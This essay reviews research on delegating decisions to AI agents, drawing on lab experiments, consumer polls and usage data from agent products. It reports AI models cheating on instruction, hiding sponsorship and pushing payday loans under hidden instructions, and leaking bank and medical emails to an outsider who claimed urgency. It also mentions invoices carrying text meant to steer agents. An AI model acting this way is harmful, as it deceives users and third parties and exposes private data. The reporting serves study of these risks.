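Now the provider cuts the agent's bias to $500. She expects a loss of 6.25 and delegates, but her actual loss is 25. The improvement has raised her loss from 9 to 25, because she now delegates to an agent that still isn't worth using. If she anticipated only 15% of the bias, roughly as participants did in most of the nine problems, she would accept any agent with a bias below $2,000.

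When customers expect an agent to share their tastes, one with unusual tastes can lose more than one whose tastes are even more unusual. Suppose another agent suits the average customer perfectly, but one customer wants $400 more in checking than average. If she expects the agent to share 40% of that difference, she thinks it will fall $240 short. She therefore expects a loss of 2.4² = 5.76 and delegates, but she actually loses 16. A customer who wants $600 more than average and makes the same assumption expects a loss of 12.96. That is enough for her to refuse, so she loses only 9.

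The model leaves out learning from experience, although a customer whose checking account held $500 too much every month would presumably notice. Participants in the experiment received no feedback either. The results therefore apply best to decisions that people delegate once, or whose quality they can't easily judge afterwards, such as the choice of a pension fund.

### Telling an agent what one wants

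If a user can tell an agent what she wants, it needn't rely on what suits the average person, but she may leave something out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy her a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out.

One experiment compared two ways of informing an AI agent. The 267 participants chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and the AI's decisions could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write well. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. One agent received only a participant's first 13 choices, and another received only the participant's instructions. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude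 Opus 4.5.

The agent that saw the participant's past choices picked what the participant picked 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent that followed written instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about the participant. Two past choices were enough to match the result from instructions, if they came from the harder pairs.

The three-point difference is small, about one decision in 33. Both agents got more than a quarter of the decisions wrong. Some of those mistakes were probably unavoidable, since people often choose differently when they face the same gamble twice. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, got 75% right, about as many as the AI.

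Ellis and Huang traced the gap to the instructions people wrote. They had Claude write instructions based on each participant's 13 choices, and an agent that followed these matched 73% of their new choices, so better instructions were possible than most people wrote. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, although GPT's instructions did no better than people's.

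Instructions worked worst for people whose choices were hardest to sum up in a rule. Someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair simply divides the odds in the first by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice her preference should stay the same. Participants who showed no such reversals did about equally well with either agent. For those who showed four, the most the experiment could detect, the agent that saw their choices did about six points better.

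Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that matched them better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most of them (82%) picked an agent they expected to be at least as good as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate. The comparison included fewer than 200 people, so it may have missed a small ability to pick the better agent.

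When a user supplies both kinds of information and they conflict, which one the agent follows may depend on its model. In these conflicts, agents running on Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for agents running on GPT-5.4. For example, if a customer tells her agent to keep at least $500 in checking but has often let the balance fall to $200, one agent might keep the $500 minimum while another might let the balance fall as she has.

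People may also resist an agent that learns from their choices, even if it serves them better. In TWI's lottery research with Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, participants were less willing to use the algorithm that inferred their preferences than the one that maximized the average payoff. They mostly stuck with their first decision about whether to delegate. But after a lottery paid nothing, users of the preference-inferring algorithm became more likely to drop it, while users of the payoff-maximizing one did not.

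This may be because users of the payoff-maximizing algorithm know its rule, so they can attribute a payoff of zero to bad luck. A user of the other algorithm can't tell whether she was unlucky or the algorithm got her preferences wrong. But an algorithm that maximizes the average payoff ignores how its user feels about risk, so it will take gambles that a cautious user would have refused.

### Whom the agent serves

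In the failures described so far, the agent misunderstood its user. An agent may also be serving someone else. Cheong and colleagues point out that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, and lets an agent serve several principals only if all of them knowingly agree. An AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it, the tools it calls and the user.

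Suppose the customer tells her agent to pay the water bill as cheaply as possible. The model's training affects how literally it takes the word "cheaply". The developer may have added hidden instructions to recommend a partner's payment plan. The payment service determines which options the agent sees and in what order, and the invoice may contain text meant to influence the agent. The customer's instruction is only one influence on the agent, and she cannot see or change most of the others.

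Cheong and colleagues cite a test of sponsored recommendations that suggests such influence is hard to notice. The models often concealed that a product was sponsored, and they promoted payday loans when hidden instructions told them to. They left things out or framed them favorably rather than lying outright. Outsiders can also take over an agent without the provider's help. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, which Cheong and colleagues also cite, agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than their owner said the request was urgent.

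If several parties steer an agent, a user has to decide whose character matters. In *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) report four randomized experiments on how far trust in an AI's maker carries over to the AI itself. Trust carried over more when the maker could steer the system, and less when the user could steer it or the system was more autonomous.

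The effect of steering by the maker makes sense, because a steerable system will do what its maker wants. The other two results are more worrying in light of the argument by Cheong and colleagues. Even when a user sets the agent's goals, the maker has trained the model and may still write its hidden instructions. An autonomous agent also keeps whatever priorities it acquired in training. In both cases the maker still has a great deal of influence, but users may stop thinking about it. Vanneste and Puranam's theory predicts this shift of attention away from the designer.

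Saffarizadeh and colleagues studied trust, whereas Schleef (2026) designed an experiment to measure what people would pay for a loyal agent. Participants choose from lists of lotteries that an algorithm has selected and ordered. One algorithm uses only the participant's preferences, while the other also uses the platform's objective. After ten rounds with each, participants can pay to change their chance of getting one or the other for the final ten. A low payment would be ambiguous, because even participants who value loyalty would have no reason to pay for the first algorithm if they didn't notice that the second was costing them money.

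### Wanting agreement and giving permission

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer an agent that agrees with them about what to do but for reasons they reject, or one that shares their values but reaches the opposite conclusion. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, and the researchers used the scores to give each participant three AI advisers.

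In one of eight dilemmas, the choice was between going to a friend's birthday party and staying home to prepare a work presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser said to go because being there would show that she cared. The second also said to go, but because it would help her reputation. The third said to stay home because she would be a better friend in the long run if she didn't overextend herself.

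When participants chose whom to ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but not the expected decision, 40% of the time. They picked the first kind 31% of the time and the second 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative still based on what they care about.

But the third adviser may not have been disagreeing with participants. Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred decision from their questionnaire, and a person who values friendship more than achievement may still stay home the night before a presentation. The researchers acknowledge that measured values may not match actual decisions. Asking participants beforehand what they would do would have shown whether they were choosing an adviser that challenged them or one that agreed with them.

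The preference faded when participants considered new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, and no adviser was reliably preferred over the others. The share of cases in which people refused all three rose from 12% when the adviser would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act for them.

The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both used the same six tasks. The options always included an adviser that shared the participant's values and reached the decision they favored, yet many people who would have consulted an adviser wouldn't let any of them act. They may have doubted that an adviser would handle the new task as well as the old ones, since they couldn't see what it would do. Or they may have wanted to keep control for its own sake (a control premium). The experiment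 can't separate these explanations, and the tasks were hypothetical.

### Convenient beliefs about ability

People may be more willing to delegate a decision when it is real and unpleasant. Hüholt and Szech asked participants to choose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children. About one decision in ten led to a real donation. Participants could also delegate the choice, but then they would never learn the outcome.

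Some participants could delegate a decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. In the first study, with 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the person. In the second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. In both studies, most people decided for themselves, and those who found the choice harder were more likely to delegate. This suggests that people who delegated probably weren't just indifferent to the choice.

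Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. Yet in the first study, 44% of those who delegated to it said it would make a better decision, a reason only 4% gave for delegating to a person. The AI was a neural network that Hüholt and Szech had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it was imitating people much like those who thought it would do better.

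The second study gives some evidence that this belief was convenient. Hüholt and Szech told some participants that the decision was real and others that it was hypothetical, and asked everyone to rate AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5.

| Possible delegate | Delegated, hypothetical | Delegated, real | Rating of AI, hypothetical | Rating of AI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 26% | 30% | 2.63 | 2.81 |
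| Another participant | 21% | 16% | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Whether a donation is real has no effect on an AI's ability. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people who faced a real choice and had an AI available talked themselves into a higher opinion of it, because this let them avoid the choice with a good conscience. The random assignment supports this reading, since people who already admired AI should have been equally common in every group.

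However, the increase was small, and the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding whether to delegate, so they may have raised their opinion of the AI to excuse their decision. This makes the higher ratings weak evidence that flattering beliefs cause people to delegate. Making a real decision may instead have led people to think harder about what an AI could do.

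People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible for the decision, by about 0.76 points on a five-point scale when they delegated to a person and about 1 point when they delegated to the AI. Delegating may have made them feel less responsible, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate. Hüholt and Szech say they cannot tell which from their data. In their first study, 19% of people who delegated to the AI mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. This motive may have been weaker among people who chose the AI, or they may have been more comfortable saying that it would decide better.

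Similarly, a manager who has to choose which of two employees to lay off might conclude that an AI agent is a better judge mainly because she dreads the decision. Asking her to review the agent's choice before it takes effect wouldn't help much, because looking for faults would bring back the responsibility she was trying to avoid.

### Obedient agents

Delegation can also make it easier to cheat. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people reported the results of ten die rolls that only they could see. Each roll paid the reported number in cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

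| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

To cheat, a participant who writes rules has to tell the machine, for example, to report a 6 when she rolls a 2. With the dial, she can ask for profit without telling the machine to misreport the roll. Köbis and colleagues argue that this vagueness makes cheating easier on the conscience. In a second experiment, where people could also choose to report for themselves, the shares among those who delegated were nearly the same. Changing the labels on the dial didn't alter the result either. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall as much as it did when people wrote explicit rules.

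Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent, by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. This is close to the result for written rules and far below that for the dial. Participants showed no clear tendency to ask for more cheating from the AI than from the human.

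When instructed to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though it cost them money. These models are about two years old, and current ones may comply at different rates.

The AI agents were better aligned with their delegator than the humans were, if alignment only means doing what she wants. They would probably have felt safer to her too, though Köbis and colleagues didn't measure this. The cost fell on whoever was paying for the die rolls. An agent can therefore be loyal to its user and still treat other people unfairly, so they have some reason to be wary of an AI that works for someone else.

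Such an agent may not be safe for the delegator either. Suppose she tells it to get the lowest water rate, and it claims a pensioner's discount that she isn't entitled to. She didn't ask it to lie, and she may never find out that it did. But if the water company finds out, it may well demand that she repay the discount.

Köbis and colleagues also tested messages meant to stop AI agents from cheating. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity reduced cheating less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the participant's instructions instead of the system's. But the ban has to name the particular kind of cheating, so a provider would need to foresee every lie that might save a customer money, such as falsely claiming a pensioner's discount.

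## Surveys of what people say they would delegate

Most of the experiments so far involved one kind of decision, such as an investment or a donation. Survey researchers can ask about many parts of life, including some that would be hard to study in a laboratory, such as a cancer diagnosis or a breakup. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, and those answers depend a great deal on how the researchers ask the question.

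### Trust in ability and in interests

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) proposes that four factors shape whether people want to delegate a task to AI: their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in the AI. Lubars and Tan drew up 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to deciding a verdict on a jury, and recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate one task each. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. Everyone then chose between no AI, a human leading with help from AI, an AI leading with help from a human, and full automation.

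People most often wanted the human to lead with help from AI. None of the 100 tasks had an average rating closer to full automation than to the next option down. An average that high is hard to reach, because with five people rating a task, at least three would have had to choose full automation.

Trust correlated with these choices more strongly than anything else. One trust item was about capability ("I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task"), and another was about alignment, or trust that the agent's actions would "protect my interests and align with my values". The table shows how strongly several ratings correlated with the amount of AI involvement people wanted, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

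| Rating | Doing the task oneself | Asking someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's ability | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Trust that it serves one's interests | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Social skills the task requires | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Creativity the task requires | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Harm if the task fails | Not significant | Not significant |

People therefore seem to care about an agent's interests almost as much as its ability. However, both items begin with "I trust the AI agent's", and someone with a generally good opinion of AI might agree with both without distinguishing between them. Because each person rated only one task, Lubars and Tan also couldn't tell whether some people favored AI for everything. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's choices.

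Motivation had no significant correlation with delegation after correction for the number of tests, but it may explain some individual cases. People rated reading a bedtime story to their child as less risky than scheduling a business meeting. Yet they wanted less AI involvement in the story, with an average of 1.8 on a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), compared with 3 for the meeting. Only about five people rated each task, so this is only weak evidence that people keep some tasks because they like doing them.

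### What people want to keep

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area. Having each person rate nine tasks makes it easier to separate differences between tasks from differences between people.

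The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People chose "the entire amount" in 15% of cases, "none" in 16%, and something in between in the rest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

People were divided over personal finance, wanting to hand over the entire task in 17% of cases and none of it in 19%, both above the overall figures. The five finance scenarios covered jobs such as budgeting and analyzing financial statements. None involved paying a bill, and the closest to a payment was renewing or cancelling subscriptions. Someone could want an agent to do all of these jobs and still refuse to let it pay their rent.

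People also rated how much they would trust three delegates on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they trusted a human worker (3.41) and a team of a human and an AI (3.43) about equally, and an AI agent alone less (3.02). When they considered such a team, they wanted the AI to lead somewhere between "a little" and "a moderate amount" (an average of 2.65).

The preference for a human worker over an AI agent is the reverse of what several paid experiments found. This may be because the human delegate in those experiments was often just another participant, while survey respondents may picture "a human worker" as someone trained for the job.

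Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each rating was related to the amount of automation people wanted, holding the others constant. People who rated their trust in the agent one point higher wanted 0.47 points more automation on average. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected it to save them money. Concern about privacy made no difference once the other ratings were included.

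Trust mattered even though people were told to assume the AI could do the whole task. They may have ignored that assumption, or their trust may have depended on something besides ability. Wheeler and colleagues asked whether the agent would be optimized for its provider's business goals rather than the user's needs, but left the answers out of this model, so some of the apparent effect of trust could come from worries about the provider.

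The survey also asked whether people worried that handing a task to an AI would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling. Those who worried more wanted only slightly less automation. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" lowered the desire for automation by about 0.3 points, compared with 1.9 points for going from complete trust to none.

This worry differs from the control premium because it is about doing a task rather than deciding how it turns out. Someone who keeps a journal, for example, may want to write it herself because writing helps her think. An approval button would not help her, though it might satisfy a customer who only wants the final say over her payments.

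People who wanted any automation could describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues sorted 2,156 of these answers. In 66% of them, people asked for help or collaboration, in 48% they asked the AI to do the work itself, and in 26% they asked for both. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work while a person keeps authority over important decisions.

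But only 8.8% of the answers mentioned keeping review, approval or a veto. Other respondents may have taken this for granted, since few people giving instructions to an assistant would add that they remain in charge. Still, the figure is far lower than in polls that list approval as an option. For example, when the digital identity company Signicat asked Europeans what would make them more comfortable with AI opening a financial product for them, 39% chose keeping final approval, according to IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026). The questions differ in other ways, but people seem more likely to ask for control when someone suggests it.

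### Doctors, teachers and companions

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. A Saudi cultural center's digital wellbeing program surveyed them in July and August 2023, when few people had used an agent that could act for them. Respondents said whether they agreed with four statements about giving AI a role in their lives.

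| Role for the AI | Average share who agreed | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | 75.7% | 50.8% and 89.2% |
| Mental-health advisor | 60.6% | 33.0% and 85.9% |
| Teacher for one's child | 49.8% | 24.9% and 77.4% |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 25.6% and 71.3% |

Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to rely on AI where mistakes are serious and somebody has to be accountable. Another possible explanation is the wording of the statements. The "companion" was there to "support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like an assistant than a friend, and the advisor was a chatbot for talking through a "minor" problem. Both of these statements began with "I would use", while the other two began with "I would let", as in "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". People may have been more willing to use a tool than to let a machine do something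 to them or their children.

Differences in wording might also explain why mental-health support came second here but last in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. Someone can talk to a chatbot about a bad week without giving it any authority, but would find it harder to say how much of their journaling or emotional self-reflection they would want an AI to do. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and one covered only Americans.

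Trust in online information was the best predictor of willingness. In the statistical model, the chance of accepting an AI doctor was 30% for people whose trust was one standard deviation below average and 55% for those one standard deviation above. (The paper contradicts itself about which end of the scale means more trust, so this result depends on the researchers having coded it correctly.) Optimism about the future was a weaker predictor, and loneliness barely predicted willingness, even for AI companions.

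In every role, women were less willing than men to accept AI. The gap was widest for doctors. After adjustment for other factors, 49% of men and 35% of women would accept an AI doctor. The gap between men and women stayed about the same size regardless of people's levels of trust, optimism, anxiety or loneliness.

After similar adjustments, the most and least willing countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points. People in Egypt were among the most willing and those in France among the least. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trust in institutions and shortages of doctors and teachers. The statement about the doctor doesn't mention an alternative, so a person who would otherwise wait months for an appointment may have compared the AI with no doctor.

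Differences in how people answer surveys could also contribute. Agreeing with any of the four statements meant accepting AI, and people in some countries may be more inclined to agree with survey statements in general. The researchers note that the survey's design and weighting were not suited to explaining differences between countries.

### Opposite headlines

*70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, presents a survey of 2,299 American adults from the site's January 2026 report. The research firm Forrester titled its own survey *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*. Both can be right because PYMNTS tracked interest in 54 personal uses of agents, while Forrester asked people in three countries about an agent that completes a purchase and pays by itself. Three-quarters of Forrester's respondents were uncomfortable with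 such an agent.

The same customer's answers could support both headlines. She might want an agent to find her a cheaper electricity supplier, but not to switch her contract without asking her.

Even polls about purchases alone give very different results. The table below lists Signicat's poll with three others. Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* reports the results of a poll by Ping Identity, which sells software that controls what users and agents can access. Ecommpay, a payments company, surveyed 1,750 people in five European countries, as Salivio reports in *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (2026). SEON, a fraud-prevention company, surveyed 2,026 American adults in October 2026, according to The Paypers.

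| Question | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with AI taking action with one's approval | 5% | Ping Identity |
| Would trust AI with a high-value purchase | 8% | Signicat |
| Want an agent to complete purchases with one's approval | 13.9% | Ecommpay |
| Would trust AI with a small purchase | 19% | Signicat |
| Would let an agent spend money, but no more than $100 | 42% | Ping Identity |
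| Uncomfortable with an agent using one's card for a requested purchase | 50% | SEON |

The 5% and the 42% come from the same survey. When Ping asked about comfort, 56% chose low-stakes support, 29% recommendations, 5% action with approval and 3% routine transactions without it. These shares add up to 93%, so people apparently had to pick one answer. If so, someone comfortable with both recommendations and approved purchases may appear only under recommendations. For spending, Ping instead asked people to set a limit, and only 22% ruled out financial transactions altogether.

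Ecommpay's question is also harder to say yes to than SEON's. Someone who doesn't want an agent to shop for her, perhaps because she enjoys shopping, may still not mind if it uses her card for something she asked it to buy.

Biometric Update's headline also overstates the results in its article. The only decline the article mentions is in the share of people who fully trust organizations with their identity data, which fell from 17% in 2025 to 12%. This doesn't show that trust in agents fell or that security incidents were the cause.

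Ping's results from India look even more contradictory. According to CIOL's *Can Enterprises Trust AI Agents With Autonomous Access?*, 70% of Indian consumers would let AI make decisions, but only 3% would let it act without final approval. A Ping executive explains that people distinguish between deciding and acting. This is plausible, but "decisions" could mean anything from choosing a film to choosing a mortgage, and people may have had minor ones in mind.

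In the same survey, 73% of Indian respondents said they would let an agent read their email to save five hours a week. Many poll questions mention only what a person would give up, but this one also mentioned a benefit. Ping didn't ask a similar group the same question without that benefit, so we can't tell how much the promised five hours affected the answers.

The sponsors' interests probably affect the questions they ask. SEON offers businesses tools to recognize customers' AI agents and approve trusted ones, according to The Paypers' *SEON expands Know Your Agent tools for AI agents*. SEON's poll asked whether strong identity verification would increase people's trust, and 39% said yes. SEON's interest in the answer doesn't make it false, but a company that sells agents might have asked how many hours they save.

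### What people say they fear

Some of the worries in these polls are about capability. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Are Ready for AI to Steer the Cart* reports that 95% of consumers have at least one concern about shopping with agents. One such concern is that the agent will buy the wrong item. In SEON's poll, 39% of people didn't trust an agent to recognize a suspicious situation.

Few of the polls ask directly whether people worry that an agent won't share their interests. The closest result is Ping's finding that 71% of people, and 87% in India, worry that an agent acting for them could misrepresent their personality or values. An agent could do this because it serves someone else or because it has misunderstood its user, so the result doesn't separate worries about alignment from worries about capability. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that a group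 of global banks warned of the dangers of shopping through agents. But the claim in its title about what consumers think comes from the banks, which stand to lose money if agents move customers' savings elsewhere.

The most common fraud concerns in SEON's poll, at 20% each, were that a scammer would gain access to the agent or the user's accounts and that the agent would share personal or financial information without permission. The first is clearly hijacking, but the second could be a betrayal by the provider, a trick by an outsider or an ordinary mistake. Unlike Kormylo's warnings about the two advisers, these polls don't separate deliberate harm from accidents, so they can't show whether people mind betrayal more than an equally harmful mistake.

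SEON also asked who should be responsible if an agent completes a fraudulent transaction. Of the 885 people who gave an opinion, 65% named the company behind the agent and 14% named themselves. Wells Fargo's terms, by contrast, hold the customer responsible even when an agent exceeds its mandate, so a customer who assumes that the agent's provider will pay may feel safer than she is.

Control comes up in most of the polls. FF News reports that 49% of the more than 3,000 adults surveyed by Aevi, another payments company, worried about payments going through without their clear consent. When SEON asked what would increase trust, 50% chose human support when something goes wrong and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. A further 23% said nothing would increase their trust.

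A customer who asks for a way to cancel a wrong payment may just want her money back, and a promise to refund every error might satisfy her equally well. The polls don't offer people a choice between the two, so they can't separate a control premium from a sensible wish to limit losses.

### Answers without an agent

Surveys can't show what people would choose if an agent were available and could save them an hour's work. When Wheeler and colleagues asked how much people would pay for an automated version of each task, the median was $10 for a single use, but one answer was $200,000. Respondents didn't have to pay, so they could name any amount without consequence.

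People also can't easily foresee how convenience will change their minds. A customer may sincerely say she wants to approve every payment before she has had to approve forty in a month. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in December 2026 according to The Paypers, has some American subscribers approve each transaction an agent makes, which is the arrangement many people ask for. OpenAI can't learn from poll answers how many of these subscribers will read a purchase before approving it.

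People may delegate more or less often than they say they would. Hüholt and Szech's participants delegated to an AI more often when the donation was real, so a poll about imaginary donations would have underestimated how often they would delegate. In other situations, such as a first payment from a real bank account, people might be more cautious than they had predicted.

Experience with agents could also change people's answers. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate more of it. Using AI may have reassured them, or they may have tried it because they already liked the idea. To find out which, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they started using an agent, including those who later stopped using it.

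## How people delegate to agents in use

Since late 2025, several companies that run AI agents have published records of how people use them. These companies earn more when people delegate more, and outsiders can't inspect the raw data, so it helps that a few smaller studies have observed or questioned users directly.

### What people hand over

In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can fill in forms, send emails and buy things. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified the requests that 100,000 users made to this agent up to late October. Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of requests. Learning and research made up 21%, media and entertainment 16%, and shopping 10%.

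The five most common single tasks were helping with course exercises, summarizing research, creating or editing documents, searching for products and searching for research. For most of these, the user can look at the result before it affects anyone else. Making a purchase, a separate category, wasn't in the top five. This may reflect caution, but people also look at many products for each one they buy.

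People who had Comet from the first day made nine times as many agent requests, on average, as those who joined when it opened to everyone in October. Part of the gap may come from time, since the first group had 15 weeks to use the agent and the last group had three. The first group also consisted of people who paid $200 a month for Perplexity's top subscription or whom the company picked from a waiting list, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to what a typical bank customer would do. (Five of the study's six authors worked for Perplexity.)

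OpenAI's records show a similar divide. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines use of Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, but fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used it in the previous 28 days, compared with 17% of those with business accounts and almost all of OpenAI's own staff. Low trust in the agent's ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference. OpenAI's staff can use Codex as much as they like and learn from colleagues who use it all day, while someone at home may have no task that seems worth the trouble.

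Codex users are delegating increasingly large tasks. By an automated estimate, the share of personal-account users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of the year. More than 10% of users had three or more agents working at once at some point each week. Someone running that many agents can't follow every step, even if they told a pollster they wanted to approve each one.

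People still keep some decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a typical session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, according to a model that read the transcripts.

Users who understood the subject of the task delegated more work with each prompt. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her program had to enforce. Experts may delegate more because they trust themselves to spot mistakes, or because they write fuller instructions, so the agent needs to stop less often.

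### The controls on offer

How people supervise an agent depends partly on what the product lets them do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025.

| Control | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Works autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
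| A detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| Asks before sensitive operations such as editing files | 3 |
| Browser agent that asks only before high-risk steps such as payments | 4 |

Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some may have an undocumented stop button. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments.

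On some business platforms, a manager who wants to stop one agent may have to stop all of them. Comet's users had little chance to intervene between giving the agent a task and seeing the result, so rare interruptions wouldn't show that they trusted it.

People who receive messages from an agent have even less information. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells other people by default that they are dealing with an AI. So the landlord who might object to a message from his tenant's agent may never find out that she didn't write it.

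### From approving to watching

Claude Code offers more control than most of these products. In early 2026, users had to approve each action by default, such as changing a file or running a command, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

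Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Later they let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

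This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't mean that experienced users watch closely. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad command when it comes up. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Suppose that people who approve each step interrupt 1% of turns, and people on automatic approval interrupt 21%. If 20% of sessions are automatic, the overall rate is

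0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%.

If 40% are automatic, it is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

These made-up rates reproduce the whole increase without either group becoming more watchful. The company's report gives interruption rates by experience but not by approval setting. Rates by approval setting would show how close this example is to the truth.

Few of the common reasons for interrupting an agent seem to involve stopping a dangerous action. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories.

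Some of the supervision came from the agent. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when the agent is unsure what its user wants. They offer less protection if the agent is pursuing a different goal or has been hijacked by a stranger's instructions, because it may then have no doubts to raise.

The growth in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Users may have got tired of clicking. Everyone also starts on manual approval by default, so people who wanted automatic approval all along would switch only once they found the setting. And experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however they supervised. Anthropic acknowledges the last two possibilities.

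Cautious users may also have left. In a group of 100 new users, 20 might always use automatic approval and 80 might never use it. If all of the 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Few people use any product that heavily, and those who do probably liked it from the start.

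The later study of 400,000 sessions slightly supports this explanation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But people who abandon a session may keep using the product, and novices aren't necessarily cautious. To separate the explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session and include those who quit.

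Between August and December 2025, interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent had become more reliable. This doesn't contradict the finding that experienced customers interrupt more turns than new ones, because the staff figures count interventions per session and track a product that was changing.

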